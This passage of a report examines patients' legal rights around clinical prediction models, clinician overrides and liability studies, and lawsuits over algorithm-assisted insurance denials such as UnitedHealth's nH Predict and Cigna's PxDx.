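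Starting in January 2025, another federal rule required makers of certified health record software to give users 31 items of information about the predictive models they supply. These included what data trained the model, how the developer checked it for fairness, and how it performed in external validation. A hospital with this list would have known much more about Epic's old sepsis model than the first buyers did. In December 2025, however, the health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation, and that proposal may since have become final. The rule was for software users and never gave patients a right to see the list.

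### Britain's data law and the duty of candour

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". A nurse clicking through without thinking would not count as meaningful involvement, which helps the woman slightly. The Act made it easier for organizations to automate most decisions but kept tighter limits on those based on health data. When a significant decision is automated, the organization must tell the person and allow her to make her case, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

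If a nurse did think about the score, the woman's best right probably comes from the duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, health care providers in England must tell the patient what they know about it and apologize. This duty applies whether or not a decision was automated.

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that opaque models undermine it. They distinguish not yet knowing why something went wrong, which is normal in medicine, from using a system whose design prevents anyone from finding out. In their view, a meaningful explanation would cover the clinical features that drove the score, the reasoning in medical terms, and the model's known error rates for patients like her. They would require strong explanatory functions in high-risk tools, such as those used for emergency triage, but would require less of software that schedules appointments.

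This goes too far as a reading of the law. The hospital can tell the woman that software rated her as low risk, that staff delayed a review because of it, and that nobody knows why the model discounted her confusion. That is an honest account of the known facts, and Ibrahim and Hudson accept that the duty doesn't demand certainty. Their case is better as an argument about what hospitals should buy. They answer the objection that doctors are opaque too by pointing out that patients can question a doctor. This is true, but the doctor's answer may also be a reason invented afterwards.

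The investigators in the example gave up too early. They could have run the model again with the heart rate the patient would probably have had without beta-blockers. If the score rose sharply, they would have a good explanation without seeing the model's weights. This test requires a working copy of the version that ran that day, which a hospital can ask for in its contract with the vendor.

For compensation, she could sue the hospital for negligence or the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act follows the EU's old product liability rules, so she would not get the new directive's presumptions.

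### Whether clinicians must tell patients about the model

Most of these rights are useless to patients who don't know that software was involved in their care. Many ethicists think that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when it is. Ploug and Holm argue that patients have a right to refuse AI involvement in their diagnosis, which they can't do if nobody mentions it. Others point to risks that patients should be able to weigh, such as biased models or poor performance at a new hospital. Ursin and colleagues suggest that failing to tell patients may amount to deceit.

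In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) disagrees, at least for software that advises a clinician and doesn't change while in use. He argues that if a model is too unreliable, the hospital should limit the model's role or not use it, because asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility from the hospital to her. He also sees a double standard in requiring disclosure, since doctors don't warn patients about their own unconscious biases. He adds that a right to refuse anything one has a rational concern about would extend far beyond AI, for example to how insurers manage care.

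The point about responsibility is good. A line about AI on an admission form would not help the woman in the emergency department, and the hospital's lawyers might later use it against her. But Hatherley is too optimistic about the alternatives. His list of safeguards includes heat maps to help clinicians spot irrelevant influences, and the evidence that they do this is poor. The comparison with human bias is also imperfect. Patients know that a person is treating them and that people have prejudices, but the woman didn't know that software had ranked her.

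His argument is much weaker after an injury. Disclosure can't transfer a risk to a patient who has already been harmed, and without it she can't ask for an explanation under Article 86 or make a plausible claim against the manufacturer. A hospital could reasonably keep routine disclosure brief, record every use of a model in the chart, and always tell a patient when a model may have contributed to harm. Experiments have found that trust drops when physicians disclose AI use, which is a real drawback but a poor reason to keep an injured patient from learning what happened.

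Some US states already require disclosure. Texas requires clinicians to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis. California requires a notice on messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

### The rights compared

| Right | Holder | Trigger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: copy and correction of data (GDPR) | Anyone whose data the hospital holds | A request | Covers the score but not how the model produced it |
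| EU: human review and explanation of the logic (GDPR) | Person subject to the decision | A solely automated decision with significant effects, perhaps including a score on which others draw strongly | A clinician's real involvement defeats it |
| EU: explanation of the AI's role (AI Act, Article 86) | Person who considers herself harmed by the decision | A decision based on a system listed in Annex III | Most diagnostic devices and many older systems fall outside it |
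| EU: compensation (Product Liability Directive) | Injured person | A defective product marketed after December 9, 2026 | A missed diagnosis is not in itself a defect |
| US: copy and correction of records (HIPAA) | Patient | A request | No right to the model's logic |
| US: freedom from discrimination (Section 1557) | Patients of federally funded providers | Discrimination through a decision tool | The duty to search misses tools that don't use the characteristic as an input |
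| US: facts about predictive models | Users of certified record software | Use of a model the software maker supplies | Patients have no claim, and the government has proposed removing it |
| UK: human review (2025 data law) | Person subject to the decision | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A nurse who considers the score defeats it |
| England: account of the facts and apology (duty of candour) | Patient, or family if she has died | A serious safety incident | Someone has to recognize the incident, and the cause may stay unknown |

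## What happens to clinicians who disagree with a model

Most of these legal rights help a patient only after something has gone wrong. A nurse or doctor who thinks a model is mistaken can act sooner, but if she is wrong, her employer may discipline her and a jury may hold the disagreement against her.

### Ways to disagree at work

Suppose a sepsis alert appears for a patient whose nurse is sure he doesn't have sepsis. Her quickest option is to ignore it, which she can do where an alert requires no particular action, as at Stanford. But then nobody who reads the record later can tell whether she considered the alert or never saw it. Many record systems let her choose a reason for dismissing the alert from a menu or type one. This takes a few seconds, helps the hospital work out why staff dismiss alerts, and gives her some evidence that she thought about it.

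A clinician who wants the model fixed has to report the fault to the hospital staff who run the software or to the vendor. In the United States, telling the vendor has an advantage if the product is a medical device, because the manufacturer, unlike the hospital, must report a dangerous malfunction to the FDA even when it hurt nobody. But the vendor may still refuse to explain a score because the formula is a trade secret.

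### Nurses who felt bound by an alert

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal published the account of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. When an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, she thought it was wrong because he had leukemia, which can affect white blood cell counts much like an infection. Hospital rules called for a blood draw. She could override the alert with a doctor's approval, but she said she would face discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the blood. The patient did not have sepsis.

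An unnecessary blood draw is a small harm, and a hospital can reasonably accept many of them to catch a disease that kills quickly. The case also doesn't show how often nurses who disagree with an alert are right. But the rule as Beebe described it penalized nurses only for wrongly overriding an alert, so they had little reason to act on their doubts, even well-founded ones.

A survey of 1,042 nurses by the union National Nurses United, released the same month, suggests she was not alone. About a quarter said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against a patient's interests. Of those, 17% said they could override it, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The union campaigns against some uses of AI, so these figures are a poor estimate of how common the problem is among all nurses.

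Hospitals generally reply that clinicians are in charge. A spokesperson for Kaiser Permanente, whose nurses have picketed over AI, said clinicians make the care decisions and AI is there to support them, according to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*. The California Hospital Association agreed that clinicians should have the final say. These replies don't address Beebe's complaint, because she could override the alert but was afraid to.

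### What California did about overrides

In 2026 California's legislature passed two bills on the subject. AB 2575 came closest to Beebe's situation. It would have required hospitals to give staff written notice that they could override a system's output when proper care called for it, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. It would also have barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding an output or relying on one. Workers would still have had to meet the usual standard of care, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but praised its goals and urged the legislature to revisit them.

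California's governor signed AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that hospitals and clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve professionals' ability to use their own judgment when AI informs care. A stricter April draft would have banned any clinical decision based solely on a system's output, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, opposed early versions as too broad and became neutral after the bill's author narrowed it.

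It is unclear whether the new law would forbid the rule Beebe described. Her hospital could argue that asking a doctor is a reasonable step, and she could argue that the threat of discipline left her no real choice. The ban on retaliation would have helped her more, but Newsom vetoed the bill that contained it.

### When the jury learns that the model was right

Discipline is a matter for the employer, but a doctor who overrides a model may also have to defend herself in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how potential jurors would react in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), published in NEJM AI. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. For 652 of them it was a brain bleed, and for 682 it was lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned them to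 different versions of the story and asked whether the radiologist had met his duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
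| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In both cases, the radiologist looked considerably worse if the model had found the abnormality, but got no significant protection if the model had missed it too. These results suggest that using AI can hurt a radiologist in court much more than it helps, unless the jury hears how often the model is wrong.

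Learning that half the model's flags were false removed the whole penalty for disagreeing in the brain bleed case. In the lung cancer case, the share fell by less than 6 percentage points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. According to AuntMinnie, the researchers suggested that people saw the two illnesses as differing in severity.

The 1% figure is misleading because it depends on how rare the illness is. It is the false omission rate, the share of a model's "clear" results that are wrong. The model on the imaginary ward of 1,000 patients missed one ill patient in five, but only 4 of its 886 clear results, or less than 0.5%, were wrong. If 1% of scans show a bleed, a program that calls every scan clear has a false omission rate of 1%, even though it never finds a bleed. Jurors may have forgiven the radiologist because they wrongly took the figure to mean that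 even an excellent model had missed the bleed.

Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the study, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that simple facts such as false positive rates can strongly influence juries. But a radiologist can offer these facts only if she can get them, and the FDA's public summaries omit the specificity of most AI devices. If the vendor also keeps it secret, she may be left without her best defense.

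### Reading the scan twice

A second experiment by the same group varied how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available from the start. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with its result.

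Of the people who read the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) who read the double-reading version. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts give 41%. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study, which used the same hypothetical bleed, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the added liability for disagreeing with the AI.

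However, the patient was no better off, because both radiologists saw the same flag, overruled it and missed the same bleed. Participants may reasonably have thought that a doctor who looked twice had taken more care. A hospital that adopted double reading because of this study would be protecting itself legally, but it would need other evidence that the extra reading finds more bleeds. The trial by Everett and colleagues, which also varied whether the clinician or the AI went first, doesn't provide that evidence.

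### Treatment advice in America and Germany

Legal scholars used to worry that if courts favor standard treatment, doctors might reject a model's personalized advice even when it is better. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern on 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added Germans, including hospital physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

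Everyone read about Ella, who has ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she is harmed in every version. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. Sorting the averages by the dose Ella got separates the effect of the AI's support from the effect of the treatment:

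| Dose Ella got | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated the same dose about 0.4 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. German physicians gave the AI's support even more weight when the dose was nonstandard. Leaving the decision to medical experts may therefore not help a doctor who overrides a model. For German adults, the AI's support made a clear difference only when the dose was standard.

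The effects are modest, though. Every average rating is above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to think a careful doctor could have made even the least popular decision. Rejecting nonstandard advice also seems to add little risk for a doctor, since participants rated accepting and rejecting it about equally.

### Why doctors may order more tests

In the NEJM AI study, a radiologist who overruled a model's correct flag got less support from jurors than one who went along with a model that wrongly called the scan clear, though the patient was equally badly off. The difference was 23 percentage points for the brain bleed and 15 for lung cancer. Jurors see the first radiologist as having dismissed a warning, whereas the second made an error that the software made too. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of the Brown experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong,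 this will be used against you." Evidence of the disagreement may also be easy to find, since some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

Ordering another test is the safest response for a doctor who disagrees with a model. Suppose a radiologist reviews flagged scans from 1,000 patients, thinks they all look clear, and is wrong about 10. If she dismisses all the flags, those 10 patients could sue her. If she orders another scan for everyone, 990 patients get a scan they didn't need, but hardly any would have grounds to sue.

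For the patients, the extra scans are worthwhile only if finding one bleed does more good than 99 unnecessary scans do harm. That could well be true of a quick scan for a brain bleed, but it is less likely if the next step is a lung biopsy or if testing delays treatment for a stroke. The clinician's fear of a lawsuit pushes her towards testing in all these cases. It also adds to automation bias, because she now has a selfish reason to accept the model's answer.

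None of these experiments counted the tests doctors ordered, so defensive testing remains a prediction. It is plausible, since *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which over 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

### From a short story to a courtroom

The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to who would win a real trial. Participants read a short text and answered alone, while real jurors hear experts contradict each other, listen to the doctor testify, get instructions from a judge and argue among themselves. Even without AI, 56% and 65% of participants sided with the patient, although doctors have long won most American malpractice cases that reach a jury. Some of that gap arises because hospitals tend to settle cases they expect to lose.

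Differences between versions of a story are more trustworthy, because the rest of the story stays the same. The penalty for overruling a correct flag appeared with both illnesses, and the 74.7% in the newer experiment is close to the 72.9% in the first. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the 2021 study and also found the same preference for doctors who accept standard advice, but they collected their data in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

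Deliberation could shrink these differences or enlarge them. If *p* is the chance that a juror favors the patient, and 12 jurors make up their minds independently, the chance that most of them start out on the patient's side is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k} p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

The chance of an initial majority is about 56% when *p* is 56.3%, the figure without AI, and about 92% when *p* is 72.9%. Since the initial majority usually prevails, a 17-point gap in individual jurors' judgments could become a 36-point gap in jury verdicts. But a good expert witness might explain false alarms well enough to eliminate the gap.

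The stories also start with an injured patient who sues. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the hardest thing to prove. A doctor's overall legal risk also depends on how often her decisions injure patients, and a doctor who overrides only bad advice will injure fewer of them. Most real claims settle out of court, so these attitudes would most likely affect how much insurers and hospitals offer to settle.

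### The American Medical Association's proposals

Under current US law, physicians are generally responsible for malpractice whether or not they used AI, and AJMC quotes Sheppard as saying software companies have little legal exposure. On November 9, 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

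*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants protection for physicians who use a product as intended when the product injures a patient. Vendors would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. Hospitals, insurers and others who require a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

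The disclosure rule is the easiest to defend because it would give doctors the error rates that influenced mock jurors and help them judge the model before anyone is hurt. Protecting doctors who reject a model's advice would reduce the pressure to agree with it. But the wording of the law matters a lot, because a doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert after examining the patient deserves more protection than one who dismisses it without an examination.

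The case for keeping clinicians liable is that they are often the last people who can catch a mistake. Leaders of the Federation of State Medical Boards have argued that physicians should remain accountable for their use of AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. Experiments show that doctors often accept wrong advice, and protecting those who follow a model from liability could make them check it even less. However, nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits makes doctors check a model more carefully, and the mock juries suggest that this fear could instead make them agree with it more.

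The AMA's framework for AI agents, published in October 2026, offers a sensible way to divide responsibility. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, accountability should depend on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a doctor should not be liable when triage software misjudges a patient without the doctor knowing, or when a model uses outdated records that the doctor can't check. A radiologist who has the scan in front of her has much more control, so she has a weaker claim to protection from liability.

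Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the AI systems they make, because opacity makes flaws hard for hospitals to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts increasingly hold AI companies responsible for what their systems do. But in an Alabama case over a death after heart screening, the developer was not held liable because its license left final medical decisions to doctors.

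California's vetoed AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were no longer liable because a clinician had failed to override the system, according to CalMatters. If a state shielded doctors but let companies keep such defenses, an injured patient could have only the hospital to sue, or nobody.

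## Appeals and lawsuits over algorithm-assisted coverage denials

Coverage review offers the best figures on what happens when people contest a decision, because American health insurers record their denials and patients can appeal them. By contrast, nobody counts how often nurses object to a sepsis score or how often they are right.

Many of these figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal program mainly for people aged 65 and over. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that these plans made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. They therefore overturned more than 300,000 denials and left about 2.8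 million unchallenged. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved.

### nH Predict and Gene Lokken

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022 and needed rehabilitation. UnitedHealthcare, his Medicare Advantage insurer, paid for about 19 days of it and then stopped. His family disagreed and paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. Brown (2025), in *Lawsuit over UnitedHealthcare claim denials continues*, puts the cost at roughly $12,000 to $14,000 a month.

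Lokken's estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a model made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The model compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing facility. The estimate is useful for planning, but it can't show when a particular patient is ready to leave. If similar patients stayed for 17 days on average, some may have needed 10 days and others 30.

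The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth treated the estimate as a limit and used nH Predict in place of doctors, and that employees who departed from the model's estimate risked losing their jobs. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner. Such a target would be good evidence for the plaintiffs because it would leave very little room for judgment.

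Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) also points out that the plaintiffs had similar experiences. UnitedHealth approved care for most of them, then ended it after 8 to 19 days. This similarity is weaker evidence, since lawyers choose plaintiffs partly because their stories match, and many people need only two or three weeks of rehabilitation anyway.

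### UnitedHealth's account

In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says doctors make every denial at naviHealth. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors decides by Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the model to prepare for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care or safety equipment at home.

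Even if all of this is true, the model could still affect who loses coverage. Coordinators also use it to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, and each review is an opportunity for a denial. Suppose that each review has a 10% chance of ending coverage. The chance that a patient loses coverage after *n* reviews is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

Over three weeks, increasing reviews from once a week to once every three days gives a patient seven reviews instead of three and raises her chance of losing coverage from 27% to 52%. The schedule would still greatly affect that chance even if a doctor judged each case carefully without seeing the model's estimate.

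These percentages are invented. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. But if its records show that denials cluster around the discharge dates nH Predict projected, and patients' medical notes don't explain why, the model probably influenced the denials.

### The "90% error rate"

The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023) is best known for its allegation that the model had "a 90% error rate." It also alleges that UnitedHealth knew this and kept using the model because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. No court has found that either figure is correct.

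The 90% "error rate" is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If that figure and the 0.2% appeal rate were both right, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win about 18 of those appeals. The error rate would then be based on only 20 cases and couldn't be used to tell how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

The 0.2% appeal rate also looks much too low for these patients, since people in Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12% of prior authorization denials in 2023. But the complaint's underlying point holds even at 12%. If patients don't appeal about seven out of eight denials, an insurer can save money on bad denials even if it loses almost every appeal.

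### Why contract claims survived

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim decided which parts of the lawsuit could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so his ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did what they say.

Medicare patients normally have to finish the appeals process before they can sue. The process has four levels, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). An independent review organization reviews the case and then reconsiders it. The case next goes to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council.

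None of the plaintiffs had completed all four levels of appeal. They alleged that nobody could, because UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and it paid the few claims that got close to a final decision. Tunheim waived the requirement to finish the appeals process, partly because patients had to pay for care or go without it while they waited. A high success rate on appeal can be misleading, because a patient who wins and is denied again three days later counts as a success but may still have to leave the facility.

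UnitedHealth was more successful in arguing that federal Medicare law overrides state law. Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims on this ground, including the claim that the insurer had acted in bad faith. The remaining two rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care.

The case is therefore now much more about who made the decisions than whether they were right. The plaintiffs could win without showing that nH Predict was inaccurate, and if doctors really made the decisions, they could lose even if it was terrible.

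### Disclosure without the source code

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs a large part of the material it had argued was irrelevant to a contract dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to produce documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and documents from its internal AI review board. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, UnitedHealth must also identify the people who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members.

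The company does not have to disclose the model's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it. This makes sense for the remaining claims, because disciplinary records are much better evidence than code of whether employees felt free to disagree with the model. But the lawsuit may therefore end without anyone outside the company learning how accurate nH Predict is.

Elkins also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The plaintiffs put the rate at 8.7% in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The rise is suspicious, but UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and model at the same time, so stricter reviewers could explain some or all of it.

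One way to separate the two is to look at care that naviHealth reviewed without the model. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If denials rose as steeply there as in nursing facilities, the model was probably not the main cause. Elkins denied the plaintiffs' request for policy documents about the rehabilitation facilities and hospitals because UnitedHealth doesn't use the model there, but that is also why they would make a good comparison.

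### Damages and the timetable

The plaintiffs have proposed a measure of damages that would not require them to prove that each patient needed more care. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) calls it a "price premium", the extra amount customers paid for a plan because it promised decisions by clinicians. In response, UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing a regulator-approved price by awarding damages. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Elkins let UnitedHealth add this defense on September 1, 2026.

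In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for class action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because in September Elkins asked both sides to propose extensions. Even on the May schedule, a trial would come more than five years after Lokken's fall.

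### The inspector general's count

The best evidence on how often these denials are wrong comes from a report by the federal health department's inspector general, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (HHS OIG, 2026). It covers requests in June 2024 to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, which provide nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The 19 insurers in the study denied 12% of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

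| Out of 1,000 requests for admission | Number |
|---|---|
| Insurer denied the request | 120 |
| Patient or provider appealed | about 22 |
| Insurer reversed the denial | 20 or 21 |
| Insurer upheld the denial on appeal | about 1 |
| Nobody appealed | about 98 |

The 95% rate among the appealed denials can't be applied to all 120, because people don't appeal at random. A hospital is more likely to appeal when it has a strong case and the paperwork to support it, so the other 98 denials may have been more reasonable. But some patients may have been too ill or confused to appeal, and their need for care may have been greater.

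A reversal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. If the hospital left out a therapist's notes and sent them with the appeal, the insurer could have been right to deny coverage at first and to approve it later. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, though it makes little difference to a patient waiting in a hospital bed.

If every reversal does count as a wrong denial, the total depends on the unknown share *q* of unappealed denials that were also wrong:

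$$\text{wrong denials} \approx 20.5 + 98.4\,q$$

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials out of 120 |
|---|---|
| None | about 21 |
| 13% | about 33 |
| 50% | about 70 |
| 95% | about 114 |

The 13% comes from a 2022 study by the same office. Its experts reviewed a sample of Medicare Advantage denials and judged that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This method is much better than counting reversals because it doesn't rely on patients to appeal. However, the sample covered all sorts of care, and denials of nursing facility admission may be wrong more often than most. In the newer study, reversals amount to 17% of all the denials, not counting any mistakes among the 98 that nobody appealed.

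The inspector general cautiously concludes that some patients were initially denied care they needed and that the unappealed denials are a cause for concern. Reviewing a random sample of those 98 would provide an estimate instead of a guess. Medicare could also ask why one insurer denied 23% of requests and another only 0.4%, since differences between patients are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

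### What the count shows about algorithms

NaviHealth handled half of the requests in the study and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they reviewed themselves, and other contractors denied 9% of theirs. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

Critics often cite these figures alongside the lawsuit, but the study doesn't attribute any denials to an algorithm. It also covers decisions about admitting patients to a facility, while most of the plaintiffs say UnitedHealth ended their stays too early. Insurers judged the admission appeals in the study themselves, whereas appeals about the end of a stay go first to an independent organization.

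UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of prior authorization in May 2023, a year before the period the inspector general studied. If so, naviHealth reached its 97% reversal rate without the model. That would weaken the theory that nH Predict is the main problem, but it would not clear the company, because even without the algorithm, doctors would have issued many denials that were overturned on appeal.

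### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The lawsuit over Cigna's PxDx system raises the question of whether a doctor's sign-off on a denial amounts to a meaningful review. The software compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna covers the test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a doctor to deny. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

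Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. The company says a denial doesn't stop anyone from getting care, because patients have already had the procedure. This is a fair point about physical harm, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

PxDx is easy to understand because it is a list of tests and the diagnoses that justify them. It probably doesn't count as a clinical AI model, since nobody has shown that it learned from data. The main complaint is that doctors signed denials without reading the patients' files. An interpretable system doesn't protect patients if the person responsible for checking its output spends only a second on it.

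A federal judge in California allowed part of the patients' lawsuit against Cigna to continue in 2025. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on October 30, 2026, the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, arguing that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. They have a good argument, because hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over one unpaid bill for a few hundred dollars. Cigna will probably argue that the 3 million claims have too little in common, since some of the denials were presumably correct.

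### Medicare's own pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required very little prior authorization. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports fewer than 400,000 reviews in 2023, or about one for every hundred enrollees. In January 2026, the government began a six-state pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of outpatient services that Medicare considers prone to overuse, such as skin substitutes for wounds and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

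Medicare pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to deny requests. The program has several safeguards against this. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and patients keep their usual right to appeal. Medicare also audits the companies and can penalize them for poor performance.

The audits are probably the most useful safeguard. Both UnitedHealth and Cigna say that doctors made their denials, so requiring a clinician's decision would not have prevented either lawsuit. Appeals catch only the denials that somebody contests, but an audit can include patients who gave up, if Medicare picks cases at random and the auditors don't know what the company decided.

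Patients have complained about the WISeR pilot, and a lawsuit is seeking the government's records on it. Complaints justify an investigation, but they can't show whether the pilot denies necessary care more often than it prevents useless procedures. To find out, the public would need to see each company's denials, appeals, reversals and audit results, and the payments it received.

### When courts made states explain a formula

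Two older cases show what can happen when a court does examine the formula. Both involved formulas that Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, used to decide how much help disabled people would get at home.

Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and many of their budgets fell sharply. When participants asked why, the state called the formula a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose it, and the plaintiffs' experts found that it rested on badly flawed data. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its records and built the formula on the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it violated participants' constitutional right to due process.

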